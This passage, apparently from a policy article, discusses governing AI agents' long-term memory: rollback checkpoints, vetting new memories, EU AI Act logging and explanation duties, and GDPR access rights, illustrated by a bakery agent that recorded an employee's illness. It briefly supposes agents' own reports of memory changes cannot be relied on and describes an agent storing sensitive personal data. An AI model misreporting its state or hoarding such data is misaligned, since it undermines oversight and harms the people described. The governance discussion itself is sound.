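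Another principle, runtime assurance, covers memory more directly. Under it, developers should keep checkpoints they can roll back to and check new information before it enters long-term memory. Organisations should set rules for how long memories last and who can use them. Monitoring for changes should not depend on the agent's own reports. This is voluntary guidance based on research and industry practice, not a set of tested remedies, and the report says the evidence behind its principles varies.

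The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the companion report, Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for organisations to interpret their output, and Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision. If a stored memory was one of those elements, a proper explanation would have to mention it, which the company could do only if it could trace the memory's influence.

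The right of access in EU data protection law already covers some inferred memory. The ChatGPT histories in Dash and colleagues' study came from requests under Article 15(3) of the GDPR, and they included inferred entries. But those entries were among internal messages that most users would not know to search. If a company stored the same inferences as vectors, users could learn very little from a copy of the numbers.

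This right belongs to the person the data describe, not to the operator as such, so the bakery owner could not use it to study the agent's memory of the business. The employee whose illness the agent had recorded could ask the bakery for a copy, but would have little reason to ask unless they knew the entry existed.
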